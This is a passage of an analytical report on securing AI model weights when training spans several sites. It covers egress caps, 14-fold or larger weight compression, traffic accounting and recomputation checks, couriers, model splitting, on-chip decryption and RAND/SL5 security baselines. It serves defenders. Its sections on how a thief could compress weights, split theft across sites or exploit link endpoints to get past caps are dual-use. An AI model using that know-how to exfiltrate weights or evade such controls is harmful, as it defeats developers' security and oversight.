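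A slower theft also gives defenders more chances to notice it. If they have a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, a 100-day theft succeeds 37 percent of the time and a 25-day theft 78 percent of the time. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a very fast theft may be over before anyone can respond, while one that takes years may yield a model no longer worth having. If the theft takes days or weeks, a security team has time to step in.

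RAND tightens the cap as the security level rises. At SL3, one option limits each interface's total output per year to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights. At SL4, a single limit covers all network connections together, and hardware must enforce it, for example with cables that cannot carry more. RAND suggests 5 percent a year but says that setting the figure needs more research. For the 2-terabyte model, 5 percent is 100 gigabytes a year, so an uncompressed copy would take 20 years to leave. At SL5, one option allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network by any means, including disks and paper. For models smaller than 12 terabytes, this is looser than 5 percent a year, but SL5 also includes the SL4 measures, so the stricter limit would apply.

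In March 2026, the cross-industry group working toward SL5 published a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). According to the draft, a hardware limit on outgoing data is valuable because it holds even if nobody detects the theft, but it depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, the draft states that "alternative controls are required."

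### Whether ordinary work fits under a cap

In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt made a detailed case for caps in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post for the AI safety research organization Redwood Research. He was most uncertain about how much text a developer's best model would write over its lifetime, relative to its number of weights. He expected the total data sent out to exceed the size of the model by a few orders of magnitude at most, and thought it might be smaller than the model.

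Greenblatt's example was a future model whose compressed weights would take up 100 terabytes. Suppose it writes a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token compresses to 1 bit, the books take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights. At 0.1 bits per token, they take up 10 terabytes, so a cap could let out all the books but not the full weights.

To compress text that far, the developer would run a weaker model, whose loss it could accept, outside the protected data center. This model predicts what the stronger one will write, so only the corrections have to leave the data center. A small experiment for the post compressed text to below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits unlikely without further measures.

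He gave the plan about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past the data center's physical security. He gave about a 60 percent chance that caps would, with some effort, be a useful line of defense but not a strong guarantee. He also warned that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

Greenblatt suggested that a developer might train its model in a separate data center with even stricter limits, then carry the finished weights to the serving site by hand. This makes sense for a run on one campus, which needs to send out little more than progress reports and test results. A cap should therefore work best at a training campus, but adding a second site removes that advantage.

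*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold the company's model weights, and calls them more experimental than its other new measures. The limits were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult, but Anthropic expected to lower them enough over time. The controls required engineers to find out what data was leaving and why, which had the early benefit of helping them detect and respond to threats. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for possibly cutting the weights off from outside networks altogether. Its threat model at that stage excluded state attackers.

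*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Anthropic, still calls limits on outgoing data a promising defense and looks for ways to tighten them by shrinking the model's answers. A compression model adapted to the topic reduced chatbot answers to about 10 percent of their original size, versus 18 percent without the adaptation. On competition math problems, asking the model for a succinct rewrite brought answers below 4 percent.

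In the most extreme method, the strong model sends only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full response. On harder benchmarks, this let the weaker model solve 7 to 38 percent of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved. On easier benchmarks the figure was 23 to 72 percent, but the weaker model often did about as well when it answered its own questions. The tests covered math, science and code, where answers are easy to check, and the method may not work for creative writing or advice.

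RAND's experts may disagree about caps partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. RAND notes that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits per second, so people who only read results need very little output. Ten pages of text a day is about 30 kilobytes per user, while half an hour of video is more than 1 gigabyte. Supporters of caps have the better argument when people read text, but critics have it when users want video or machines exchange data with other machines. Training across several sites is an extreme case of data exchange between machines.

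### How small a thief can make the model

RAND advises defenders to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. It also warns that a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from only part of a model, perhaps a quarter. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress the weights if willing to spend time repairing the model afterward.

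The paper's best-supported result comes from Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Compressing the model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and then retraining it on 1 billion tokens lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The retraining used roughly 0.01 percent as much text as the original training, so it would add little to the costs of a thief who can already run the model. The exam score probably understates the damage, because the model's prediction error on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. With 28-fold compression, the exam score fell to 48.4 percent.

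The evidence that larger models can shrink as much or more is weaker. Qwen2-7B, with 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent on the same exam at about 1.5 bits per weight, but Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as many tokens. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B might withstand 160-fold compression. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not fully test what the recovered model can do. At that ratio, all 70 billion weights would fit in less than 1 gigabyte, which is hard to believe without such tests. A factor of 14 therefore has some experimental support, and a cautious developer can't rule out a factor of 100.

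Compression can make theft of the weights much more likely to succeed. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion weights that serves only text, and a 0.1 percent chance per day that the developer notices the theft. Under their highest assumption about how much outgoing data a thief can use, stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days and succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188 days and succeeds 83 percent of the time.

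Attempts to make weights resist compression had little success, as special training made them only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. A watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made, worked better. If each site's copy had its own mark, a developer could identify which site a stolen copy came from, though only after the theft. The experiments did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose.

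### What the cap has to let through

In the two-site example, each site sends out as much data per day as 8,640 copies of the model, or about four copies if the sites synchronize every 500 steps at 4-bit precision. A cap on all data leaving a site has to be at least this high, or training stops. The table applies the formula to each case.

| What the cap allows | Data per day | Full copy, thief uses whole allowance | Compressed 14-fold, whole allowance | Compressed 14-fold, 1 percent of allowance |
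|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL4 example, 5 percent of the weights per year | 0.27 GB | 20 years | 17 months | Over 140 years |
| The 20-gigabyte cap | 20 GB | 100 days | 7 days | 2 years |
| Synchronization every 500 steps, 4-bit | 8.6 TB | 6 hours | 24 minutes | 40 hours |
| Synchronization at every step, 16-bit | 17,280 TB | 10 seconds | Under 1 second | 71 seconds |

A thief could hardly take over a whole training link without ruining the run, so the last column is more realistic for the two kinds of synchronization. But even with only a millionth of the heaviest traffic, a thief could send out a compressed copy of the weights in about eight days.

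Reducing how much the sites exchange probably wouldn't make a useful cap possible again. Suppose that a run lasts 100 days, or 864,000 steps, and that the cap keeps the total leaving each site below one 2-terabyte copy of the weights. An exchange at 4 bits per weight takes half a terabyte, so the cap permits three exchanges, while synchronizing every 500 steps would take 1,728. If the sites compressed their exchanges 146-fold, as was done for Covenant-72B, the cap would permit roughly 70 to 145 exchanges, or one every 6,000 to 12,000 steps. DiLoCo's results were already slightly worse with 1,000 steps between exchanges.

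To protect the weights, the cap on outgoing data should stay below the size of the smallest copy a thief could use, which is about 143 gigabytes if the weights are compressed 14-fold. A cap that low doesn't allow even one 4-bit exchange between training sites, and it allows only five to ten exchanges if each is compressed 146-fold.

Training a bigger model doesn't help. For two sites, the number of exchanges n that fit under such a cap satisfies

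n < (bits per weight a thief needs) / (bits per weight a site sends in each exchange).

When a site only serves text, a model ten times larger takes ten times as long to steal under the same cap. In multi-site training, the synchronization traffic grows with the weights, so the developer has to raise the cap tenfold too, and the larger model takes no longer to steal than the smaller one.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the site that generates samples sends back only text and scores. In the earlier example, that site's 28.8 billion tokens a day would take up about 6 gigabytes if they compressed as well as the chatbot answers in Rinberg and colleagues' tests and the scores added little. At that rate, sending out a full copy of the weights would take about 330 days, and a copy compressed 14-fold would take about 23. A cap can therefore still slow a theft from the sample-generating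 site, even though the training site has to send it complete copies of the weights all day.

### A cap around all the sites together

Synchronization traffic goes to a known partner over dedicated fiber, not to the open internet, so the developer could let it pass freely and cap only what leaves the group of sites as a whole. Similarly, the traffic between buildings on a single campus can be enormous without any of it leaving the protected area. In RAND's SL4 benchmark, the protected area can be as small as one device or as large as a data center. Drawing the boundary around several data centers extends the same idea to a larger area.

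A cap on outgoing data is still useful when training spans several sites. A thief who controls servers at one site could send the weights to another at full speed, but would gain little because the other site already has them. To get the weights out of the group of sites, the thief would still have to send them through a capped connection.

A perimeter that joins several sites depends on the outer boundary of every site, and the sites have to share one cap on outgoing data. If each of four sites may send out 20 gigabytes a day, a thief with access to all of them could take a different quarter of a 2-terabyte model from each and finish in 25 days. To keep the theft at the 100 days it would take through one site, the developer has to limit each site to 5 gigabytes a day. One forgotten maintenance connection at any of the four could still defeat the cap. This is especially likely at new sites,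 where builders and equipment vendors may need temporary connections after training has begun.

The perimeter also depends on both ends of every link. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the traffic only while the thief controls neither end. A thief who controls the encryption equipment at one end and can reach the fiber outside can send data out with no useful cap. Four sites in a ring have four links with eight ends, and the 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan would have 46 ends. If, for illustration, each end had a 0.5 percent chance per year of coming under a thief's control, the yearly chance of this happening to at least one end would be 3.9 percent for four sites and about 21 percent for 23. The risk of theft would be lower, because the thief would still need access to the weights and the fiber, but it grows with every link.

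Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, at each connection between facilities. They say it is an open question whether even this can secure a long-distance connection against a state, and for now they confine each weight enclave to a single facility. Distance matters because a developer can watch 200 meters of cable behind its own fence much more easily than 700 miles of fiber across open country.

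A cap around a single site limits theft even when every other network defense has failed, but a cap around several sites does so only while the links between them stay closed. A developer whose caps are still loose, as Anthropic's were in May 2025, may lose little protection today by adding a second site, but it loses the chance to tighten the caps around each site later.

### Checking the traffic instead of limiting it

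If a developer can't limit the volume of data on a link, it can still restrict and inspect what crosses it. The simplest control is to fix the destinations, so that equipment at each end accepts traffic only from the other end and sends it nowhere else. This keeps a misdirected copy of the weights from reaching the internet, but the control is already part of the joined perimeter and fails with it if the thief controls either end.

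The developer can also account for every byte. Training traffic is much more predictable than customer traffic, because the size of each exchange follows from the number of weights and the training method. But the volumes are so large that, with full synchronization, an error of 0.01 percent leaves up to 1.7 terabytes a day unexplained, enough for 12 compressed copies of the weights. Getting this below 20 gigabytes a day requires accuracy to about one part in a million. With 4-bit exchanges every 500 steps, one part in 430 is enough, so low-communication training makes this control far more practical.

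Real traffic is less regular than the formulas predict, because sites resend lost data, repeat failed steps and restore machines after crashes. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a single recovery may legitimately move 6 terabytes or more over the link. Traffic accounting measures only volume, so it can't detect an exchange of the right size with the wrong contents. Thiergart and colleagues recommend accounting and analysis of traffic patterns, but only in addition to a hard cap.

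To check the contents of outgoing traffic, the developer could recompute what the traffic should have been. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to do this for a model that serves text. A trusted log records each prompt, the answer and the random seed used to choose the answer's words. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample of the requests and compares the results. These can differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with the answer, because chips round sums differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers. The method estimates how likely each word is to result from such differences and flags words that are too unlikely.

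In tests on an open model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the share of the output that a thief could use to less than 0.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. In one example, the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model rose from about a day to more than 200 days. These results assume that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy, that thieves can't predict which answers the server will check, and that no data leaves by another route.

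The basic idea could carry over to training, because a gradient also follows from known inputs: the current weights, the batch of text and any random seeds. But several things make the check harder:

- Rounding differences matter more. A slightly different calculation usually leads to the same word, but it can change the last digits of any of a trillion numbers in a gradient. The checker can't rule out changes that look like honest rounding.
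- The traffic is much heavier. If the method worked as well for gradients as it did for text, 0.5 percent of 17,280 terabytes would still be 86 terabytes a day, or 43 full copies of the model.
- Random checks catch less. A thief needs an enormous number of text answers to carry a model, so checking a small share of them will almost certainly include some that the thief has altered. One gradient is as large as the model. If the developer checks 1 percent of steps, a theft confined to a single step escapes the check 99 percent of the time, although it would probably disturb the training run enough for someone to notice.
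- Each check costs more. The link carries the combined result of a site's whole share of the batch, so the checker has to repeat all of that work. The checking cluster also needs the weights, which gives the developer another copy to protect.

Software that always added numbers in the same order would solve the rounding problem, because an honest rerun would give identical bits and any difference would be a reason for alarm. A fixed order would probably slow training, and the developer would have to enforce it on every chip at every site.

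Recomputation looks more promising when combined with low-communication training. If a thief could use only 0.5 percent of the 8.6 terabytes that leave a site each day, stealing a full copy would take 46 days and a compressed copy a little over three. Those times are about half as long as under a 20-gigabyte cap alone. But checking one exchange would mean repeating 500 training steps, each of which takes the whole site 10 seconds. A checking cluster with 1 percent of the site's chips would take almost six days, during which the site would make about 100 more exchanges.

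## Designs that limit what one site or link can lose

A developer that can't cap or fully check the traffic between its sites can still change what each site holds and what the links carry. The draft SL5 standard of 2026 applies this approach most strictly, forbidding the links for systems that hold weights.

### One facility per enclave

Thiergart and colleagues divide a developer's protected systems into two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the outside world. It may cover several data centers and offices, joined by encrypted links. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which are isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights, including those that train and run the model.

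Each enclave has to stay within one facility. A developer may set up enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them by network. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing-data cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as solid-state drives.

These rules exclude every method of synchronizing over fiber, because even a heavily compressed exchange between training sites is too big to fit under a useful cap. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that multi-site training "may prove infeasible under this constraint" or may need methods very different from current practice. They list the rule among their open questions because they don't know whether several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a state. They ask for evidence on this and, in case the encryptors can't, for ideas about how to train across several sites without such links.

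Whether the rule is reasonable depends on the attacker. The draft assumes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. A developer that only wants to keep out criminals needs much less security, and today's leading developers are still at about that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies are at or just below SL3.

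The draft's goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A developer might install new encryptors in that time, but if its best model needs four campuses, it can't replace them with one big campus that quickly. Its earlier choice of where to build therefore partly determines, years in advance, whether it can reach SL5 within six months.

### Synchronizing by courier

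If two sites are allowed to exchange data only on drives, they could still run DiLoCo by courier. Each site trains alone for a day, writes its outer gradient to a drive and sends it to the other site. Both then hold the same two outer gradients, so each can calculate the same average and apply the same update. At 4 bits per number, the outer gradient of the trillion-weight model is half a terabyte, which fits on one drive.

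A 100-day run with one exchange a day synchronizes 100 times, close to the 128 synchronizations in the main DiLoCo experiment (Douillard et al., 2023). But the copies in that experiment trained for only 500 steps between exchanges, and they started from a model that had already trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. At 10 seconds per step, a day is 8,640 steps, more than four times the longest interval Douillard and colleagues tried (2,000 steps).

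Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that quality falls as the interval grows because the copies move further apart before each merge, so the averaged change looks less like what close synchronization would have produced. They tried combining the changes with a method borrowed from research on merging finished models, and it beat DiLoCo at the intervals they tested. These findings don't show what happens at 8,640 steps.

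With the value Rahman uses for a model of 250 billion weights, the formula in Rahman's simulator estimates that an interval of 8,640 steps between merges leaves roughly 80 percent of the computing useful, before other losses. Two equal sites would then do the work of 1.6, which is still worthwhile because anything above 50 percent beats using one site alone. But the estimate is probably too optimistic. The runs Rahman reports use intervals of only 3 to 19 steps, and the formula gives 70 percent even for two sites that merge only once, on the last day. That is hard to believe, because copies that have trained apart for so long may have found different solutions whose average is worse than either.

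The estimate also leaves out the drives' travel time. Suppose the trip takes eight hours. If the chips wait for the drives, they are idle a quarter of the time and the run has only 75 exchanges. If they keep training, each update arrives 2,880 steps late, whereas the tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* allowed a delay of two. *LACCO* (2026) reports a test of delayed updates on a model of 134 million weights. The delayed version's loss was higher than ordinary DiLoCo's by 0.10 at an interval of 10 steps and by 0.19 at 75 steps. The model was tiny, but the gap grew with the interval, and a courier's interval would be much longer.

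The three Google campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs are about 15 miles apart, close enough for a van to carry drives between them several times a day. An exchange every 2,000 steps, which is within the range Douillard and colleagues tested, would require a trip every five and a half hours. Wisconsin and Atlanta are too far apart for trips that frequent.

The courier mainly protects against remote attackers. Even if they break into a site's computers, they can't reach a drive in a van, and the enclave's cap still limits what they can send over the network. A stolen drive is also worth less than a copy of the model, because a thief who could decrypt it would have just one day's change in the weights, which is useful only with a full copy from the day before.

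The number of drives grows quickly with the number of sites. Two sites send two drives a day, while four sites that all send their results to one another send 12 a day, or 1,200 over the run. If couriers lose one drive in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance of losing at least one during the run is 2 percent for two sites and 11 percent for four. Encryption makes a lost drive tolerable as long as the key never travels with it.

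Insiders are a bigger problem. A half-terabyte drive can hold three copies of the weights if they are compressed 14-fold, and the receiving site can't easily tell whether a drive from the enclave held only what it should. One of RAND's SL5 options is much stricter, because its limit of 50 gigabytes a month includes disks. A single 4-bit exchange would use ten months of that allowance.

### Reinforcement learning by courier

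Moving gradients between sites by courier suits reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Thiergart and colleagues mention that several sites could do reinforcement learning by exchanging gradients on physical media once a day, though they call the example speculative. Rahman considers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning easier to distribute than pretraining.

It could work mainly because reinforcement learning updates the weights less often. In the earlier example, training makes one update every five minutes, or 288 a day. If two sites each trained and generated samples on their own and exchanged results daily, they would go 288 steps between exchanges, well within the range that researchers have tried. An eight-hour trip would delay each update by 96 steps instead of 2,880. Those experiments all concern pretraining, however, and a model that learns from its own attempts may react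 differently when its copies diverge.

The developer could also train at one site and use the other only to generate samples. The courier would bring new weights once a day, and the samples could return over the network, since they compress to about 6 gigabytes a day and fit under a 20-gigabyte cap. But the weights would be 96 updates old on arrival and 384 updates old by the time the next drive came, so the model would learn from samples generated by a much older version of itself. Each drive would also hold the complete model, making it far more valuable to a thief than a drive with an outer gradient.

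### Splitting the model between sites

The courier leaves a full copy of the weights at every training site. To avoid that, a developer can give each site only some of the model's layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. With two sites, A and B, a training step goes like this:

1. Site A runs the text through the first half of the layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to site B.
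2. Site B runs them through the second half, measures the error and calculates the gradient for its own layers.
3. Site B sends back how the error depends on each activation.
4. Site A uses this to calculate the gradient for its layers. Each site then updates its own weights, which never leave it.

The developer can cut the batch into small pieces and keep several in transit, so Site A can start on more text without waiting for the answer. Some idle time remains at the start and end of each batch.

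Splitting a model between two sites can greatly reduce the risk of theft. If each site has an independent 2 percent risk of theft per year, the chance of losing both halves is 0.04 percent, compared with about 4 percent for losing at least one of two full copies. But anything that opens both sites removes most of this benefit. If a shared login system adds a 1 percent chance of losing both halves, the total risk is just over 1 percent, about 26 times as high. A developer that splits its model therefore needs separate administrators for each site, but most companies have a central team that manages all their sites.

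Splitting the model between sites doesn't bring back the cap on outgoing traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batch contains 10 million tokens and site A sends 16,000 activations per token, at 2 bytes each. Each site then sends 320 gigabytes per step, or about 2,800 terabytes a day. That daily total is a sixth of what ordinary data-parallel training sends, but still 1,400 times the size of the model. Compressing the activations would reduce the traffic but also lower quality somewhat, which Rahman's simulator counts as a separate loss.

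The split run is also more fragile. If one site goes down, the other can't continue training, and if fire destroys a site, half the model is lost unless there is a backup. Keeping that backup at the other training site would put both halves in one place, so the developer needs a third secure location for it.

Keeping the halves apart becomes harder as training goes on, because developers have to test the model and generate samples from it. Every new token would pass through both sites, which over 700 miles adds at least 11 milliseconds per token, or nearly two minutes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Developers would be strongly tempted to avoid that delay by assembling a full copy somewhere. Half a model may also be worth stealing, given RAND's warning about partial copies, and a state with enough chips could try to retrain the missing layers.

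Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research suggests regularly shuffling the order of the neurons in a layer, which could make stolen pieces of a model harder to combine. The order doesn't affect what the model does, and shuffling it takes little computing time. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle don't fit together until the thief works out how to reorder them. Greenblatt proposed this against slow copying from a single data center, but it should also work against someone who robs site A one month and site B the next, if both sites apply the same shuffle. He presents it as an inconvenience for attackers, and it wouldn't stop a capable one for good.

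Secure multi-party computation is a more thorough, cryptographic way to split the weights. Each party holds numbers that look random on their own, and the parties calculate together without any of them seeing the weights. Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues (2026), who propose a system called SENTRA for training in untrusted clouds, consider the extra computation prohibitive in practice. It is not a realistic option today for a model with a trillion weights.

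### Decrypting only on the chip

Another approach lets every site hold the full weights, but in a form that nobody there can read. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips, or accelerators, to receive encrypted data, decrypt it only inside the chip and encrypt anything that leaves. Only encrypted data would then pass through the cables between chips and the server around each chip, which administrators control.

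Each chip would also carry a secret identity from the factory and use it to prove which chip it is and what software it runs. This check, called attestation, is especially useful with several sites because the developer's systems could require proof that a new site has approved chips running approved software before sending weights there. A machine that failed the check would receive no weights, even if a local administrator vouched for it.

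Current chips don't fully protect the weights at a site. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code verification depend on a secure area in the server's main processor, so the accelerator can't enforce them on its own. Makers of commercial chips also don't promise to withstand physical attacks, although each new site gives more people physical access to the hardware. And current products have no defense against someone who leaks the weights by combining permitted operations.

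Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to close the last of these gaps. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the need to trust the main processor and uses the chip's firmware to check that tasks run in an approved order. The other is to allow only large, pre-checked blocks of code that can't leak data alone or in combination. A developer could do this without the chipmaker's help, but the training software would be harder to write and change.

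The tools for managing such a system are at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which ties a model's weights to particular hardware. Its public demonstration uses simulated proofs, so it hasn't yet shown that the scheme works with real chips. Zarezadeh and colleagues write that existing secure hardware doesn't scale well and that large workloads can still leak information through side channels, such as timing or power use. They are promoting their own system, but their concern about scale applies to any training run with tens of thousands of chips.

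A chip that runs only signed software keeps out a server's administrator, but even if the chip is flawless, anyone who can get a harmful program signed can use it to extract the weights. That group should be much smaller than the staff of five sites, and it doesn't have to grow when the developer adds a sixth. Of the designs here, this one would do the most to keep an extra site from adding risk. It is also the hardest for a developer to speed up, because security features take years to design into a chip, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

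### Two encryptors on every link

Developers can already encrypt the links between sites. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors from different suppliers at each connection. This puts the traffic under two layers of encryption, so a flaw or hidden weakness in one company's device doesn't expose it. If each device has a 1 percent chance of such a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because the two companies may use the same published algorithms and one careless team may manage the keys for both.

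Each device has to meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption equipment. Government agencies and their contractors can also get devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard, known as Type 1. The draft also leaves open whether Level 3 is good enough against a leading state.

The cost of encrypting a link depends on the training method. A link that has to finish each exchange in half a second needs 32 terabits per second. If one encryptor handled 400 gigabits per second (an invented figure), the link would need 80 per layer, or 320 for two layers at both ends. With 4-bit DiLoCo exchanges every 500 steps, spread evenly over time, the average rate is only 0.8 gigabits per second, and four encryptors would be enough. Low-communication training makes strong encryption much cheaper, but it can't make a link safe enough for a tight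 cap.

More devices also mean more failures. A secure encryptor stops all traffic when it breaks, because letting data through unencrypted would be worse. In ordinary data-parallel training, that halts the whole run until an engineer fixes the device or a spare takes over. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet settled how to arrange the spares.

Paired encryptors protect against someone who taps the fiber, but not against a thief inside one of the sites. The draft uses them on the links of the outer network, which carry research results and program code but should not carry the weights of protected models. Traffic from an enclave to another building must be encrypted and also run through a hardened conduit with alarms. A developer can build such a conduit across a campus, but hardly across 700 miles. A developer that relies on paired encryptors for its training traffic is assuming a favorable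 answer to the question the draft leaves open.

### Keeping pretraining at one site

The simplest design is to pretrain at the largest campus and use the others for work that doesn't need the weights. This avoids every extra copy that multi-site pretraining would create, and it makes the cap useful again.

Keeping a training run on one campus means a slower run or a smaller model. Suppose a developer has one campus of 1,000 megawatts and three of 500. A run that would take 100 days on all four, with no losses from distance, would take 250 days on the largest alone. In practice the difference would be smaller, since the four-site run would lose some efficiency. The developer would also have plenty of other work for the chips at the other sites. But a company that expects a rival to release a better model within months will find a delay of 150 days hard to accept. The 10-gigawatt campus that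 OpenAI has leased would make the limits of a single site much easier to accept.

The developer can safely move only work that doesn't need the protected model, such as preparing text, training smaller models and running the programs that score the model's attempts. Generating samples for reinforcement learning doesn't qualify as lighter work, because the site that does it needs a full copy of the model.

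Research experiments are a larger and growing part of this. In the draft, a protected model can design an experiment inside the enclave, and the experiment then runs on separate, confined machines in the outer network. To save outgoing data, the model can send out a short plan for a weaker model outside to turn into code. If each plan takes up 10 kilobytes, a daily cap of 20 gigabytes allows two million plans, so the cap would hardly slow this kind of research.

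Some researchers need far more output than that. Greenblatt suggests giving them a second data center, with its own limit on outgoing data, next to the one that holds the weights. Large results then stay on the campus, and customers connect to a third, outer data center. He also proposes carrying the finished weights out by hand, a single transfer that executives can approve and watch.

This design still keeps a complete copy of the weights in one place, so their security depends on that campus and the people who run it. Intruders could also get in through the supporting sites, which send code and data to the training campus. They would still face the cap on outgoing data, which is this design's advantage over a second training site. This is probably the best of these designs for a developer that needs protection before better chips exist, provided its largest campus is big enough for the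 model it wants to train.

The table compares the designs, assuming that each works as intended.

| Design | A stolen copy | A corrupt administrator | A compromised link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-facility enclaves with couriers | Each training site still holds a full copy, but the cap slows a remote thief | Could put the weights on an outgoing drive | No network link between enclaves; a lost drive is encrypted |
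| Model split between sites | A thief gets only part of the model from one site | Little protection if one person manages both sites | Exposes activations; a thief inside a site could send out its part |
| Decryption only on the chip | A stolen disk or server memory is unreadable | Stops those who run the servers, but not those who approve code | The traffic is unreadable outside the chips |
| Paired encryptors | No protection | Little protection if the administrator controls the devices | Stops a wiretap unless both devices fail |
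| Pretraining at one site | One training site to rob instead of several | Fewer people with access, but no limit on what they can do there | The link carries no weights, so a tight cap is possible |

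## What a uniform security baseline across sites would require

Most of the designs in the previous section leave a usable copy of the weights at more than one site, so the weights are only as secure as the worst-protected copy. A security baseline, the minimum set of controls for every site that holds the weights, can improve the protection of that copy.

A baseline is uniform if the same attacker would find it equally hard to steal a usable copy of the weights from any site, though the controls may differ. The draft SL5 standard, for instance, sets a five-minute limit for responding to alarms in rooms where secret material lies outside locked containers. A site in a city could hire a nearby response team, while a remote campus would need its own. RAND likewise treats its lists of controls as benchmarks and accepts that a developer may reach the same goal in a slightly different way.

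Uniform paperwork is easier to achieve than uniform security, but much less useful. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, partly because many high-security organizations already use it. Many controls in the catalog leave details for the organization to decide. One requires testing whether information can get out, but lets the organization choose how often, and the draft does not set a frequency either. One site could test every week and another once a year, and both would comply. A developer with several sites therefore has to settle these details once, for all its sites.

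Average scores can also hide a weak site. Suppose that a thief has ten independent routes into a site, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success per year, for a total of about 1 percent. A second site halves the risk on nine routes but has a 3 percent risk on the tenth, so its total risk is 3.4 percent. RAND likewise says that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in the defense against another.

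### The controls, level by level

The table lists the main requirements in RAND's benchmarks and the draft standard. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a site at SL5 must also meet everything listed under SL3 and SL4. The draft standard is partial because it focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

| Part of the baseline | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and perimeter | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every public route to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders | Not even two people together can reach the weights without further approval; no phones or laptops nearby | Several armed guards at all times; frequent, meticulous device inspections | Windowless, shielded rooms with interlocking entry doors |
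| Staff | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access | A program like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel | Nobody works on the system alone; physical protection for key people | Five tiers of vetting; only the top tier enters without an escort, and always in pairs |
| Hardware | Reputable suppliers | Code audits of all hardware | Made in-house or recommended by a highly reliable source | Supplier inventory, inspections and tests on a sample of AI chips |
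| Identity and keys | Temporary permissions; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Strong random keys; automatic checks on every device | No way to recover a lost key | Keys inside each AI chip, which proves its identity before receiving data |
| Logging | Automatic alerts and manual spot checks | Hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs; all unfamiliar behavior raises an alert | As SL4 | Logs of all escorted visits; tamper-evident records of chip checks |
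| Independent testing | An elite outside team with access to code and staff credentials | A team with experience against foreign intelligence services; constant trial thefts | A permanent team looking for unknown flaws | Trial thefts, at a frequency the developer chooses |
| Cutting off access | Devices that break policy can't join the network | The security team can veto other departments | Security comes before keeping the system running | Suspension of a person's access when warning signs appear |

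### Buildings and staff

The draft applies its strictest building rules to every facility on the protected network, including remote offices. These rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive for rooms where people handle highly sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a closed shell that stays intact wherever a pipe or cable passes through, which is difficult in a building full of cooling pipes. The racks that process protected models also need their own shielding, which must reduce the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

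The draft applies only part of ICD 705. Which part depends on whether the developer is worried mainly about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and stolen research ideas. If the managers of two sites decided this separately, they could build quite different facilities under the same standard.

The draft assigns every staff job to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the person and their references. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND's SL3 is stricter about rescreening, with extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The draft relies more on continuous monitoring between screenings.

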